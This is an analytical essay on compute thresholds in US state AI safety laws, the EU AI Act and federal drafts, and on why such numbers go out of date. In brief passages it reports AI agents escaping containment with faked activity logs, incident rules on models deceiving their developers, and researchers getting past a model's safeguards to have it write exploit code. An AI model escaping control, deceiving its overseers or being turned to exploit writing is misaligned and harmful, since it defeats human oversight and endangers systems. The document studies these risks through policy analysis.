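Legislators do not have to respond to the report. For the number to change, one of them has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it and the governor has to sign it. Suppose the department recommends 10^25 on 1 January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year. The new threshold would normally apply from 1 January 2028, when the public comments behind it would be at least 19 months old. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 12 months, it falls about threefold in that time:

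2^(19/12) ≈ 3.0

With a halving time of 8 months, it falls about fivefold.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced this power with the department's report.

The yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, but the November recommendations that the Governor of California announced do address incident reporting. A bill to carry out those recommendations could also change the compute threshold, whatever the Department of Technology advises.

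### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* includes the 10^26 figure in its definition of a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as someone whose computing power meets the "technical specifications" in that definition, so amending the one figure would change which models and which companies the law covers.

The bill as engrossed, a stage before final passage, gives the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security an advisory role. From 1 January 2029, the agency must send the General Assembly and the governor a yearly report, prepared in consultation with the state's attorney general. The report must include "recommended updates to this Act, if any", which suggests that legislators meant to keep control of the definition themselves. The agency decides which federal incident-reporting rules are equivalent to the state's,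 but those decisions do not affect which models the law covers.

The Illinois review starts two years later than California's but is broader, because the agency can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of an incident. The agency also receives the incident reports and the large developers' summaries of risks from models they use internally, so it will have information that outsiders do not. In California, developers send these reports and summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology, which must review the definitions, does not receive them directly.

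However, the Illinois clause doesn't require the agency to review the compute threshold. A separate bill that Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026 was closer to California's law. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, it would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review the definitions and recommend updates.

The later start matters because the number dates from October 2023 and will be 63 months old by January 2029. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every 12 months, 2.6 × 10^24 operations will by then be enough to match the best model that 10^26 could have produced in 2023, a drop of about 38-fold. Illinois legislators can act before the agency reports.

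New York's definition is also in its statute. An American agency cannot override a statutory definition by regulation unless the legislature has given it that power. It is unconfirmed whether any New York agency has such a power over the RAISE Act. The only change to the definition so far, the March 2026 amendment, came from the legislature.

That amendment came only three months after Governor Hochul signed the act, but this is weak evidence that New York can update its law quickly. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would soon pass agreed changes to it, as New York governors often do with bills. Most of the bargaining was therefore over before the amendment reached a vote. A later proposal to change the compute threshold would start without such an agreement.

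The three state laws share wording, but changing the threshold in one doesn't change it in the others. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a large developer whose biggest model had used 6 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a safety framework under California law, which residents of Illinois and New York could also read online. But the developer would have to report incidents only to California until the other two legislatures passed their own bills.

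### The agency power in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency, rather than the legislature, to update the compute threshold by regulation, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. Unlike under SB 53, the agency would have had to make the threshold fit models that posed a significant risk of causing "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, whether or not those models were at the frontier.

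AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists three factors for the agency to consider: the compute used to train models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. If a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations had turned out to be dangerous, the first factor would have given the agency a direct reason to lower the number.

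A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation before it took effect. The board would have been independent of the Department of Technology, as California Legislature's *SB 1047* notes in its summary of the bill. It would have had nine members:

- The governor would have appointed five, subject to confirmation by the state senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
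- The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the remaining two.

No board member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry seat would have been hard to fill from a leading AI company. If the agency had missed the 2027 deadline, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until the agency adopted a regulation.

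The agency could not have changed the bill's cost floor. To be covered, a model also had to have cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. The bill itself set this amount and adjusted it each year for inflation. The floor would have severely limited the agency's ability to lower the compute threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the time by the law firm Fenwick & West, cites an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million. At that price, $100 million would have bought 1 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

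Suppose these were 2024 prices, and that the computation a dollar buys has grown 1.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumes. By 2027, $100 million would buy 2.2 times as much:

1.3^3 ≈ 2.2

The cheapest model that the law could cover would then have used about 2.2 to 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, models between that threshold and this range would still have been exempt because they cost too little. Cloud prices may not have fallen at exactly this rate, but they clearly fell. SB 1047 let the agency raise the threshold freely but gave it little power to bring in cheaper models, including the Claude models that stayed below 10^26 in 2026.

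The bill also covered any model that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The agency could have reset this operation count too, but again not the cost.

### How the European Commission can act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold, designate a model below it, and exempt a model above it.

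The first power comes from Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to amend the threshold by a delegated act when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act is a legally binding measure the Commission uses to change the less essential parts of a law. The article gives two examples of what might make a change necessary, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" (quoted by Fenwick & West). Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, so the Commission has to decide which matters more. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute count.

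Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the new number, and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the number. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the new number takes effect, whereas in the American states the old number remains if legislators do nothing.

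Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time. The Act grants that power for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews it automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

In late 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25, and dozens of models exceeded it. The word "necessary" gives the Commission wide discretion to delay changing the threshold.

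The Commission's second power is to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it on general-purpose AI. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market there. The Commission could designate a distilled model trained with only 2 × 10^24 operations because of its test scores and business customers. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

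The third power deals with models above the threshold. When notifying the Commission that a model has crossed 10^25, a developer can argue that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the full duties apply.

No single threshold could cover the more capable model A in the earlier example without also covering model B. With both designation and rebuttal, the Commission could set a threshold between them, then designate A and accept a rebuttal for B. Finding A would be difficult, because a developer below the threshold does not have to notify anyone. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to see when it has designated one.

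The Commission's guidelines on how to count compute also affect who is covered. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data that it kept private. The guidelines count both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the Commission stopped counting synthetic data, the model would fall below it. The Commission can revise the guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object, but they do not bind the EU's courts, which have the final say on what the Act means.

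### The power that the Commerce Department lost

The threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order was the easiest to change. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report to the government, and to update the definition regularly as needed. The secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need a vote in Congress. The order's figure of 10^26, which California, New York and Illinois later put into their statutes, was a placeholder that applied only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions.

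The department came close to replacing it once, in September 2024, when it proposed a regulation requiring companies to report quarterly on large training runs and computing clusters. The proposal would have raised the qualifying network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations.

The department had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation also ended the order's instruction to keep the number up to date.

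## Who wants the number changed, and who prefers to leave it?

In California, New York and Illinois, changing the threshold requires a new law, so someone has to want the change enough to fight for it. Lowering the threshold would impose costs on a few companies, which know they would be affected and can afford lobbyists. The benefit, a slightly smaller chance of a disaster, would be spread across the whole public, and few people would contact a legislator about it. Pierson saw the same imbalance protecting popular welfare programmes, and here it protects companies whose models fall just below the current threshold.

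Safety groups and companies may both prefer to keep an outdated threshold rather than reopen negotiations over the rest of the law. Legislators accepted 10^26 together with a revenue test, a cap on fines and a list of reportable incidents. If a senator introduces a bill to lower the threshold, colleagues can amend the other parts too. Safety groups might then lose a reporting rule they value, and companies might face the audits they had avoided.

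Compute thresholds may also lack organised defenders. Pensioners notice when a cheque shrinks, but hardly anybody can tell when a powerful model falls below the 10^26 threshold, and those who can are mostly researchers and staff at small advocacy groups. If laws won by such a network have too few defenders, negotiators would probably give up the updating provisions early, and few people would object when an update is overdue. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits LawAI's warning that bills omit updating provisions unless someone champions them, even though updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy".

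### What California traded away

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a passage the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*.

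Lawmakers could have met his objection by dropping compute as the test or by making the number easy to update. SB 53, which he signed a year later, did neither. He could probably accept the same number because it triggered much lighter obligations. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

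The earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General update the threshold, came closer. The first regulation was due by 1 January 2027, and 10^26 would have stayed in force until the office adopted it. But if the Attorney General found that developers with few resources, or well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to take a proposal to the legislature instead of adding them itself.

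By September, legislators had narrowed the bill in a dozen ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The table shows the changes that matter most for the threshold and for incident reporting.

| Provision | Summer 2025 version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who updates the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice |
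| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer, other than in a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Reportable only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
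| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The change in which models the law covers has had little attention, but it made the number far more important. In the summer version, 10^26 determined only which companies had duties, so a company with one model above the threshold would have had to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. Under the final law, each model has to cross the threshold itself. For a company with one model at 2 × 10^26 operations and five at 6 × 10^25, the summer version would have covered all six models, and the final law covers one. Anthropic may be in roughly this position, since most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. The legislature also removed the easiest way to update the number.

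The same negotiation also narrowed the definition of an incident. The deception clause in the summer version did not require proof of increased catastrophic risk, so it would probably have applied to the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face break-in.

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, as did labour and civil society organisations.

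This partly fits the hypothesis, because the updating power was dropped from the bill. But the power had supporters, who had got it into the bill. They may have judged it worth giving up to get a law past a governor who had vetoed the last one. They also had little time to resist, because the final amendments appeared less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

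### New York's exchange

The RAISE Act met the same objection about small companies. In 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that its fines could endanger them. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on the computation for a final training run. The cost floor was thus one of the bill's main defences until amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's revenue test.

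The exchange removed a source of drift by dropping the cost floor, which, as with SB 1047, would have exempted more models as computation became cheaper. But it also dropped the distillation clause, which made the law depend more heavily on the operation count.

Companies gained nearly identical definitions in two large states. This gives them another reason to resist an update, because the definitions would diverge if only one legislature changed its number.

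CSIS found a similar pattern across the states up to June 2026, in which the most demanding bills failed and those that passed were close to what the industry already did. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued in the bill's favour that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

### The fight over 10^25

In that endorsement, Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also said regulators should be able to update the rules, although a few days earlier legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to do so.

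By June 2026 the company wanted a lower number. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposed that federal law cover a developer that meets two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The framework says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time and that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

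On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill based on these ideas that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, responded the next day in an X post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, he added on 30 November that 10²⁵ was about one hundredth of the compute of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

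Anthropic's best argument is its own record of advancing the frontier with models below 10^26, which McCandlish disclosed in December.

The company also presents its proposals as a burden on itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The claim has some merit. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, as McCandlish believes, more of its models than theirs lie between 10^25 and 10^26, and a lower threshold would cover those models too. But nobody can confirm that Anthropic would bear the largest burden until its rivals publish their figures. The extra burden may also be modest for a company that already publishes safety reports on its models.

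Anthropic has other reasons to want a federal law. It has long preferred one national standard to a collection of state rules. Common duties would also stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety work, a concern it raised when it endorsed SB 53. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control, for example by keeping out competitors.

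Sacks has interests too, as a co-founder of Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. He is also sceptical of the danger, and told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

His best argument is about cost. If 10^26 operations cost about $46 million in 2026, as estimated earlier, then 10^25 cost less than $5 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, so the compute threshold alone would exclude few serious developers. Almost all the filtering would depend on the financial test. These invented companies show how the June framework would treat them:

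| Company | Training compute | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | No |
| Heavily funded start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Established software company | 1.2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $300 million | Yes |

If the draft bill kept this financial test, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for 2026. The word "eventually" makes the claim more plausible, because the revenue test rises with inflation but not with the size of the AI market, so more companies would meet it as the market grew.

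The point about fixed costs also holds for companies just above the threshold. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

The claim that 10^25 is 100 times too low is weaker. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 50 times that much compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10 times as much. A large gap also does not show that models near 10^25 are harmless, because the size of the largest training run at a given time is weak evidence of how much compute a dangerous model needs.

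The two sides are closer than they seem, since both say that the heavy duties should apply only to large companies at the frontier. Anthropic would pick out those companies with a financial test and set the compute threshold low enough to cover nearly all their serious models, whereas Sacks wants the compute threshold itself to keep smaller companies out. Anthropic's approach looks sounder because efficiency varies so much between developers, as long as Congress keeps the financial test.

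### What the other federal drafts propose

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June 2026. The discussion draft would have set a single federal baseline for developing frontier AI and left its use in consumer products largely to the states, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

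Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's draft bill. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models, and both would override state frontier laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's draft would also never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

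With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's draft could fix the number and still make later drift more likely, since Congress can leave a number unchanged for years, as it has with the minimum wage. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the company's own framework, in which Anthropic asked for yearly agency review and said that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal regime.

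Other proposals rely less on a compute number or say little about it:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. It would give the government access to them for security testing, without requiring its approval before release.
- OpenAI published a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it described the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the definitions of its thresholds.
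- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill in July, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, which cites the news outlet Punchbowl.

The Senate episode shows that a company can call for regulation and still delay a particular bill. The large developers also don't act as a bloc. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations every four months.

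### Does the number have defenders?

The reaction to Anthropic's draft is the best test so far of whether AI safety laws lack organised support. Critics responded within a day or two. They included Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53 under its earlier name, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

By 20 October Anthropic had promised changes. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. The network is small, but it acted quickly and had some effect.

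Its members were defending other parts of the law, however. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to what he saw as the four main criticisms. These concerned the overriding of state laws, the power to block a model, the level of harm that would justify blocking one, and updates, but not the compute number. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider this standard.

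The hypothesis needs narrowing. The laws have defenders, some of whom care about keeping them up to date, but very few people defend the 10^26 threshold itself. In the autumn of 2026, those most vocal about the threshold were a company it covers and a start-up investor. California's November recommendations did not propose a new threshold. Safety groups may have better uses for their influence, since a power to stop a dangerous model would probably achieve more than a lower threshold for publishing reports.

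The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, and the response to them will be the first real test of whether lawmakers keep the threshold up to date. If the department recommends a lower number and no legislator introduces a bill to adopt it, the missing-defenders explanation will look much stronger.

### Why this is not simple drift

In 2026, Anthropic publicly asked for a lower number, and OpenAI called for a stronger California law after the break-in. The first revision bill also came quickly, within five months of the break-in. These events do not fit well with the simplest account of drift, in which regulated companies benefit from a rule's decay and quietly block any update.

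Drift could still follow. In 2025, opponents of SB 53 persuaded legislators to remove the Attorney General's power to change the number by regulation. They can now rely on the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill to block a new number in 2027, which is less visible than fighting a regulation would have been.

The incident also showed legislators that agents had escaped and that nobody had been required to report it, so the proposals concern containment, shutdown and reporting. Failures of a compute threshold are harder to see, because legislators may never hear of an incident below it that would give them reason to change the number.

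## Does giving the number to an agency prevent drift?

Legislators may never learn that a powerful model has fallen below the threshold, and if they do, they must pass a new act to respond. Delegation, in which a legislature gives an agency the power to set or change a rule, could help with both problems. But an agency's numbers can also go out of date. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, has left one set of dollar amounts largely unchanged since 1982. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to update hundreds of workplace chemical limits at once and lost in court.

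### Why an agency might do better

An agency can usually change a regulation after asking for public comments, without a new vote in the legislature. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a LawAI paper, adds that agencies can develop more expertise than legislators, who have to deal with every subject. It also describes a compromise in which the legislature defines the category in general terms and the agency sets and updates the detailed test.

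An agency may also see figures that companies don't want to publish. Suppose it required developers to report, in confidence, the compute and test scores of every model trained with more than 10^24 operations. If the best-scoring models took about 2 × 10^26 operations one year and 7 × 10^25 the next, the agency would know that such models had begun to fall below a threshold of 10^26. It could publish the trend without revealing any one company's numbers. Legislators have to rely on voluntary disclosures, such as Anthropic's in December 2026.

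Delegation also makes it harder to block an update quietly, but only if the agency proposes one, because opponents then have to fight the proposed regulation in public comments or in court.

### What could go wrong

The companies that a threshold covers will follow the agency's work more closely than anyone else, and will supply much of its information. The pool of experts is also small. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, reports that one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The agency would need firm rules on conflicts of interest. But such moves are not evidence of bias, and the agency would know less if it refused to hire from this group.

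Elected leaders can also take over an agency's decisions. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This weakens the argument that agencies have the expertise to decide, because the office with the specialists may not make the decision. Some people would call the arrangement democratic control, since voters elect the president and not the bureau's staff.

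Choosing a number also takes more than technical knowledge. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms, usually a reason to lower a threshold, can also be a reason to raise it. If a capability comes to need only a tenth of the compute, a threshold lowered to match will cover many more small developers. Experts can estimate how many, but voters may want someone they elected to decide whether the extra safety is worth the burden.

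Developers want to know the number before they start training. A company might begin a run of 6 × 10^25 operations in March, and the agency might then lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in June. In their comments to California's expert group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI researchers Arnold and Bernardo (2025) list such surprises among three main barriers to updating. The other two are the fear that an agency will stretch the law far beyond its original subject and the risk that the agency lacks the staff or knowledge to do the job.

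Nor are agencies always quick. The Commerce Department had almost 15 months to replace the placeholder threshold in President Biden's order, and had not finished when President Trump revoked it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 12 months, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in that time:

2^(15/12) ≈ 2.4

### The SEC's unused power

Companies that sell shares or other investments to the public normally have to register them and disclose a lot of information. They can avoid most of these requirements by selling only to "accredited investors", people the SEC presumes are financially sophisticated or able to bear a loss. In 1982 the SEC set the main tests at an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million.

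SEC staff report in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) that the agency had not adjusted these amounts for inflation since the early 1980s. US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1982 and 2022, so an income of $200,000 in 2022 bought about as much as $66,000 did when the SEC chose the figure.

The official estimates show how much this changed the rule's reach:

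| | 1983 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that qualified | 1.51 million | 24.3 million |
| Share of US households | 1.8% | 18.5% |

The SEC expects the share to reach about 30% by 2032, according to InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor*.

These figures are for households, so they can overstate how many people qualify. Four relatives who live together and earn $75,000 each have a household income of $300,000, even if none of them passes the income test. Carman and colleagues surveyed individuals in January 2024 and found that 12.6% qualified, mostly because of their net worth.

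SEC staff attribute the growth largely to dollar amounts that were not adjusted for inflation, according to Cooley (2023). New ways to qualify also contributed. The SEC added a joint income test for couples in 1988 and a route for people with certain professional licences in 2020, as Ballard Spahr (2024) notes.

Since 2010, Congress has required the SEC to review the definition every four years. The agency knew about the problem but decided to keep the dollar amounts when it revised the definition in 2020. The main tightening came from Congress, which ordered the SEC in 2010 to stop counting the value of an investor's home towards net worth.

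Some people welcome the result because it lets more households invest in private companies. Fund managers also benefit, since selling to accredited investors spares them many disclosures and much compliance work, according to the trade publication Private Funds CFO. The number of eligible households grew 16-fold mostly because of inflation, so fund managers did not have to persuade the SEC to expand it that much. This is drift by the four-part test if the purpose was to limit these investments to an unusually wealthy or knowledgeable minority. The SEC had the power, the staff and a duty to review the numbers regularly, but it was not required to change them.

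### How OSHA's limits got stuck

The 1970 law that created OSHA let the agency adopt an initial set of standards quickly, without public hearings or comments. OSHA used this route in 1971 to limit workers' exposure to hundreds of airborne chemicals. Later changes had to go through a much slower process. By 1989, OSHA had completed only 24 standards for particular substances and three general health standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). At that rate, about 1.3 substances a year, OSHA would have needed more than 300 years to get through the 428 substances it wanted to reconsider.

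In January 1989 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for 428 substances in one regulation. It lowered 212 limits, raised one, left 51 unchanged and set limits for 164 substances that previously had none (OSHA, 1993). Industry groups challenged the new limits in court, and so did the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, which thought some of them were too weak.

On 7 July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole regulation. A 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene required OSHA to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk to workers before tightening a limit. OSHA also had to show that employers could meet the new limit with available technology and at a bearable cost. It had used general methods to cover many substances at once, but the court required adequate evidence for each one. In March 1993 the agency went back to enforcing the older limits,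 according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

Twenty years later, OSHA's head, David Michaels, admitted that hundreds of the limits were far out of date (Johnson 2013, *The truth that sickens and kills*). The agency later considered quicker ways to assess the risks of many chemicals (OSHA 2014). It has since tightened a few limits, including the one for silica dust in 2016, but most still date from about 1971.

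Some workplaces use limits other than OSHA's old ones. In a survey by the trade magazine ISHN, 35% of safety staff said they used voluntary limits that a private professional body updates regularly, and 24% used their own company's limits, which were usually stricter than OSHA's. But OSHA can generally fine an employer only for exceeding its official limits.

A compute threshold would be easier to revise in that it is a single number, but an agency could face the same demand for proof. If the agency had to show that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations posed a significant risk before covering them, it would need evidence about models whose developers had no duty to report anything. A legislature could avoid this by letting the agency act on reasonable estimates and collect information from developers below the threshold.

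### What American law allows

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make laws. In practice, Congress can delegate a great deal if it gives the agency what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court last struck down federal statutes on this ground in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in June 2025. A law that let an agency set a compute threshold however it liked would be vulnerable, but one that required the agency to cover models likely to contribute to mass-casualty attacks, and listed the evidence to consider, should be safe under current doctrine.

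The wording became more important in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. After *Loper Bright*, they decide for themselves what the statute means. But Congress can still expressly give an agency a choice to make, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within its powers and gave sound reasons. Compare two possible clauses:

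- "This act applies to frontier models." If an agency decided that this meant models above 10^25 operations, a court could disagree and substitute its own reading.
- "The Secretary shall set the amount of training compute above which this act applies." A court would have much less room to object, because Congress had clearly left the number to the Secretary.

The second clause also helps with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly be such a matter for an agency. *Legal Considerations* notes that a definition in the statute itself avoids many of the challenges that opponents can bring against a regulation.

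These federal rules do not govern how a state divides power between its legislature and its agencies. California's courts mainly ask whether the legislature has settled the basic policy and given the agency enough direction. The earlier version of SB 53, which let the Attorney General update the definitions within set limits, would probably have met that test. New York's highest court can be stricter when an agency relies on a vague power. In 2014 it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. An express power to update a compute threshold would avoid most of that difficulty, so politics seems a bigger obstacle than law to delegation in the states.

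### Commerce's intervention without a number

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked the public release of two models without applying any published threshold. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, classified tests and thresholds were to determine which models the system covered. By its express terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement.

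Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, by Anthropic's account, the order came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

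Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, before the letter, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software was not an export. The letter relied partly on a power to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreign nationals from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter overturned.

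Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported technique and agreed to work with the government on its future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

This approach had advantages. Commerce acted within days of Fable 5's release, based on evidence about what the model could do, and its power to act did not depend on how much compute Anthropic had used. Commerce obtained a specific fix in less than three weeks. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

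Imposing the controls by letter made policy much less predictable for companies and their customers. Fable 5's users lost access without warning for 19 days, and Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making policy through private letters to companies instead of public rules for everyone.

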